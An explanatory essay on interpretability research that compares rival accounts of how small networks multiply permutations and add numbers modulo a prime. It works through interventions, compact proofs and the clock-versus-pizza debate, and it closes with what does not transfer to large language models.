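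What observers can discover depends on what they can do. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and someone without a magnet can't tell them apart. An observer may bring a magnet for a personal reason, but the filings differed before the observer brought it.

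## A complete case: networks trained to multiply in groups

Three teams studied how the same kind of small network solves the same mathematical task, and each described a different algorithm. Researchers have a similar dispute about networks that add numbers on a clock face. These networks can be run on every possible input, and mathematicians understand the tasks thoroughly, so the tests should work at least as well here as anywhere else.

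### The task

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get another member. It doesn't matter how we bracket a longer combination, one member leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has a counterpart that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition modulo 12, which means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

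Permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of items, also form a group, but the order in which we apply them matters. Swapping the first two cards in the row A B C gives B A C, and then swapping the last two gives B C A. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives A C B and then C A B.

Five items have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. Given a pair, the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying the first and then the second. Each unit in its one hidden layer has a number for every permutation that could come first and another for every permutation that could come second. The unit adds the two numbers for the given pair and replaces a negative sum with 0. The network then scores each of the 120 candidate answers with a weighted sum of the units' activations and outputs the one with the highest score.

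### Multiplying matrices or sorting into blocks

A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use representations like this:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the right answer.
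3. For each candidate, multiply this product by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and add up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the trace, is largest for the right answer.

On a clock face, the matrix for hour h can be a rotation by 30° × h. For 10 + 3, the trace for candidate c is 2 cos(30° × (13 − c)). It is 2 for c = 1, about 1.73 for c = 2 and −2 for c = 7.

For permutations of five items, Chughtai and colleagues found that their main network relied on two irreducible representations, meaning representations that don't split into smaller ones. One uses 4 × 4 matrices. The other records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The stored numbers could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrix and one for even or odd.

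Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations of five items that keep the first item in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset, a block of the same size as the subgroup. The cosets of this subgroup divide the 120 permutations into five blocks of 24. Stander and colleagues found that the number a unit stores for a permutation usually depends only on which block the permutation is in.

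One of their examples amounts to checking whether the item that starts in place 5 ends up in place 1. Suppose the first permutation moves that item to place i, and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The item reaches place 1 only if i = j. The unit adds 2i − 6 for the first permutation and 6 − 2j for the second, giving 2(i − j), which is 0 if the item reaches place 1. The unit is active when i is larger than j, and a second unit with the signs reversed is active when i is smaller. Activity in either unit therefore rules out every candidate that puts the item in place 1. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and final place identifies the combined permutation.

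Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks to multiply permutations of five items. When they removed the units that didn't follow any subgroup's blocks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. They found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the one that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They argue that the scores resemble traces only because counting the blocks that a candidate shares with the right answer gives a similar result. They add that the two accounts can't be equivalent, because there are many more subgroups (156) than irreducible representations.

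### The same tests on the wrong network

Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the networks. It passed, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. (This is a different Wu from the one in the dispute over the interpretability illusion.) Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the whole group and the single member 0, so its networks can't be using blocks. These were the average accuracies:

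| Change | Five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the first and second inputs' numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values instead of replacing negatives with 0 | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues considered the last result especially telling because the networks' loss, a measure of error that also reflects confidence, fell sharply, which the matrix account doesn't predict. But the loss also fell in the modulo 53 networks, from 0.0711 to 0.0045. It fell because using absolute values roughly doubles every useful signal. Replacing negatives with 0 turns x into x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel across the units, leaving only |x|/2.

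These interventions could have refuted the coset account. Passing them was weak support, because networks with a different algorithm pass too.

### What both accounts missed

Wu and colleagues found more structure in how the units work together, which is easiest to see with three cards. The three places can be drawn as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners, and the matrices of these movements are a representation. Each corner also has a height, which is how far it lies along a chosen direction. The three heights might be 2, 0 and −2. For five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

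With three cards, a circuit of this kind has nine units, one for each combination of a starting place and a final place. Each unit compares two places that a card could occupy between the two permutations:

1. Find where the first permutation moves the card from the starting place.
2. Find where a card would have to be for the second permutation to bring it to the final place.
3. Subtract the height of the first of these places from the height of the second, and replace a negative result with 0.

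If the first permutation swaps places 1 and 2 and the second swaps places 2 and 3, the activations are:

| | Ends in place 1 | Ends in place 2 | Ends in place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in place 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts in place 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts in place 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Each candidate answer selects one cell in every row. Its score drops by the sum of those three cells, apart from an amount that is the same for all candidates. The right answer moves the cards from places 1, 2 and 3 to places 3, 1 and 2, so it loses 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. The candidate that moves no cards loses 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and the other four lose 2, 2, 4 and 4. The right answer always loses nothing because, for that answer, the two middle places are the same for every card. The unit that tracked the item from place 5 fits the same pattern, with heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

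This explains what each of the earlier teams saw. The number a unit stores for a permutation depends only on where the permutation moves a single corner, so it is the same for all permutations that move the corner to the same place, and these form a coset. This number is also a weighted sum of the entries of the permutation's matrix in one representation. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's stored numbers have this corner structure exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams reported. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) makes the general point that a full matrix distinguishes all members of the group except those with identical matrices, whereas following one vector distinguishes only cosets.

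Under the corner account, the matrix account is still partly right. In the example, the activations form a table that always contains the same nine numbers, one 4, two 2s and six 0s. The first permutation rearranges the table's rows and the second rearranges its columns. So the circuit does multiply matrices, but with a fixed table between them, whereas the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed multiplies them directly.

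If the network used traces, all three candidates that get exactly one card right would score the same, whichever representations it used. In the example, they instead lose 2, 2 and 4. The best formula based on traces explains 80% of the variance in the losses. Chughtai and colleagues measured their 84.8% on a trained network and a different group, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the example shows that an account can explain most of the variance and still get a step of the algorithm wrong.

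The coset account is incomplete, though not wrong. It doesn't require the units to use the same heights, and it doesn't specify most of the weights that turn activations into scores. Wu and colleagues also point out that it omits the constants the network adds to the scores, which are large in practice.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts with a method called compact proofs, which Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced in 2024 for small networks that find the largest number in a list. The researchers write a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the explanation can't simply state the accuracy. The verifier works in four steps:

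1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats the best wrong answer in the ideal network. This is the margin.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible departure. The real network must be right on all of them.

In the three-card example, the margin is 2. If no score can be off by more than 0.9, the errors in two scores add up to at most 1.8, so the right answer still has the highest score. If scores can be off by 1.1, the verifier can't guarantee this, although the network may still be right.

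Checking every input directly also gives a perfect guarantee, but it requires no understanding, so an explanation should make the proof shorter. In the corner account, the losses are the same set of numbers for every pair of permutations, so the verifier only has to run the ideal network once. It still has to compare the ideal and real networks, but the total time grows with the square of the group's size instead of the cube.

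Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five items:

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Corner account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

Although the average guarantee was 50.4%, the corner account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of the networks did depart from the account. In some, the units measured height along different directions, and in others, some combinations of corners were missing. In the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

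The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network, but a better verifier might have derived one from the same account. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst wherever the account left something open, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They conclude that a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it. Interventions complement this method because they are better at showing that an explanation is wrong than at confirming that it is right.

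*Evaluating Explanations* argues that compact proofs are valuable because they measure both accuracy and simplicity. But a compact proof doesn't show that an explanation is unique. Someone could describe the same ideal network in other words and get the same proof, and nothing rules out a quite different explanation that gives an equally good proof.

### The clock and the pizza

Addition on a clock face has led to a similar disagreement. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer represented each number as a point on a circle and seemed to add the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the clock algorithm and described a second one, the pizza algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give candidate c these scores:

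clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, or a multiple of it. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. The difference is that the pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are.

With 12 hours, w can be 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, the clock algorithm adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between 10 and 3, which is 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge, at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. The pizza algorithm fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks avoid this problem by using several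 circles with different values of w, so that numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers. One had ordinary attention, which sets how strongly each input contributes, and the other gave every input the same fixed weight. In the fixed-weight network, they isolated one circle at a time and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also rated both networks on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that the right answer's score depends less on the distance between the inputs. The fixed-weight network got 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. As they increased the role of attention, networks switched from the pizza formula to the clock formula.

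For a single network, these two descriptions conflict because they predict different scores for inputs that are far apart. They also don't cover every network. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in circles.

### Remainders, exact and approximate

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one large remainder problem with several small ones. To calculate 4 + 5 modulo 6, we can work modulo 2 and modulo 3 separately. Modulo 2, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1, so the answer is 1, 3 or 5. Modulo 3, the sum is 1 + 2 = 0, so the answer is 0 or 3. Each of these lists is called a coset, and the answer is 3 because it is the only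 number on both.

This doesn't work for a prime such as 7, which has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets instead, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle. The circle can go through the numbers in a different order, such as 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, a cosine of frequency 1 follows the normal order and a cosine of frequency 2 follows this other order:

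| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The first cosine is positive for 1, 2 and 3, and the second for 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets, just as only 3 was on both lists. Frequency 1 alone would also give the right answer, but by a margin of only 0.38, compared with 1.60 for both frequencies together.

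McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed for a good gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so raising the modulus from 100 to 10,000 roughly doubles the number needed. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew this way in transformers of both kinds and in simpler networks. Most first-layer units had inputs close to a cosine of a plus a cosine of b. Networks trained modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, which supports the comparison with the theorem.

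### Does the shared algorithm settle the dispute?

McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that use the same search method but store their data differently. On this view, the shared algorithm does not resolve the original disagreement. How each program stores its data is still a fact about that program, just as whether the score depends on the distance between a and b is still a fact about each network.

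The shared description is also easy to satisfy. By definition, an approximate coset can have almost any length. Once a unit's input has the shape of a cosine, the numbers that make it positive automatically lie next to each other on some circle, so saying that units respond to approximate cosets adds little to the finding that their inputs follow cosines. That finding and the number of frequencies are better evidence for the account, because both could have turned out differently.

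Networks can also do modular addition with waves other than cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) builds three ideal networks for this task, one from cosines, one from square waves (which jump between two values), and one from a mixture of both. It proves that all three reach perfect accuracy as the number of units grows. Telling which kind of wave a network uses therefore requires looking at its units, not just its accuracy.

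*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined what enters the first layer of units after attention in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. If the clock network added angles, its states should form a circle there. Instead, both networks' states formed a filled disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. They did find a torus in networks that receive the two numbers side by side without adding them first. The disc is a flattened version of this torus.

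If the paper is right, the clock description of these networks is wrong, and the dispute is settled at the level where it arose. But the paper isn't an independent check, since all five people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one. Its account also has to explain the large difference that Zhong and colleagues measured between the two kinds of network. Networks that start from the same kind of disc can still process it differently.

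Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found that the sum of units that replace negative values with 0 can approximate an integral. According to Wu and colleagues, this integral is proportional to the pizza formula, including the extra factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. This gives an independent reason to expect that factor.

### The seven tests on these networks

Interventions did not decide between the accounts, because the modulo 53 networks passed the same interventions. Searching for rival accounts was more productive, but this happened mostly because several teams chose the same task by chance. Stander and colleagues could check every subgroup, but a list of subgroups contains no corners or fixed tables, so even a complete search would have missed the better account.

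Limiting the map rules out some trivial successes. The permutation that changes nothing forms a subgroup by itself, and each of its cosets contains only one permutation, so every unit is constant on them. Wu and colleagues therefore define coset structure in terms of nontrivial subgroups. The definition of approximate cosets would benefit from a similar limit on their length. None of the three accounts of the permutation networks depends on a complicated map, because all three describe the units' numbers directly or through linear formulas.

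The coset and corner accounts are compatible, because the corner account adds detail to the coset account. The matrix account conflicts with the corner account if it includes a plain product and scores based on traces, but a version with a fixed table between the matrices is compatible with it. The clock and pizza accounts conflict when applied to the same network, and the approximate remainder algorithm is compatible with either.

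Closure here requires that the blocks of the two inputs determine the block of the answer. Even and odd meet this condition, since two odd permutations always combine into an even one. For five items, the only other divisions that meet it are the two extremes, which put all permutations in one block or each in its own. Knowing where one permutation sends the item in place 5 and where the next sends the item in place 1 usually doesn't tell us where either item ends up after both. So the blocks in the coset account aren't closed, and the network has to combine many of them. In addition modulo 6, the remainders modulo 2 and 3 are both closed. Approximate cosets aren't closed, because if a is within 1 of 5 and b is within 1 of 4, we know only that the sum is within 2 of 9.

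Proportionality favours the blocks as causes of what a single unit does. All 24 permutations in a block contribute the same number to the unit, and different blocks contribute different numbers. The full matrix contains more detail than that effect depends on. But if the effect is the network's final answer, it depends on exactly which of the 120 permutations is present, so no grouping is proportional. As before, the exclusion argument gives no reason to prefer one account to another.

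The corner account's advantage is clearest on the last test, length and prediction. It gave the only useful compact proofs, and it explains why networks learn one representation of the five-item group much more often than another, which had puzzled the earlier researchers because both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest set of corners has 5 members for the common one and 10 for the rare one. A circuit needs a unit for every pair of corners, so the common one takes 25 units and the rare one 100. When Wu and colleagues rank representations by this number, the order matches how often networks learn them, whereas the size of the matrices doesn't.

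Researchers still can't predict in general which representations a given network will use, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this as an open problem. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) made some progress by proving that training almost always drives each unit towards a single irreducible representation. They also predict that the matrices describing each unit take an especially simple form, which Wu and colleagues had already observed. For groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, each unit almost always ends up with the representation that was strongest in it at the start of training. These results apply to networks that square their units' inputs and train on every possible pair, so they explain the networks in the dispute only by analogy.

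### What does not carry over to large language models

Several things that made this judgement possible are missing for large language models. Nobody can list all of a language model's possible inputs, as was possible with the 14,400 pairs. There is no mathematical list of candidate algorithms for a task such as summarising a text. Training a hundred copies to see what varies is far too expensive. One unit in a language model may also serve many purposes, whereas the networks here had only one.

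Compact proofs are also hard to write, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle for larger models. Researchers have so far written them by hand. The paper suggests that crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share their features across several layers, would make this easier. Researchers would still need to find an explanation accurate enough to be worth proving. Even for the five-item networks, the best explanation failed to give a useful guarantee about half the time.

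One test from this case is easy to reuse on other networks. Before researchers treat a set of interventions as support for an explanation, they can repeat the interventions on a network for which the explanation can't be true, as Wu and colleagues did with addition modulo 53. For a language model, the second network could be a small model trained to solve a similar task in a known, different way.
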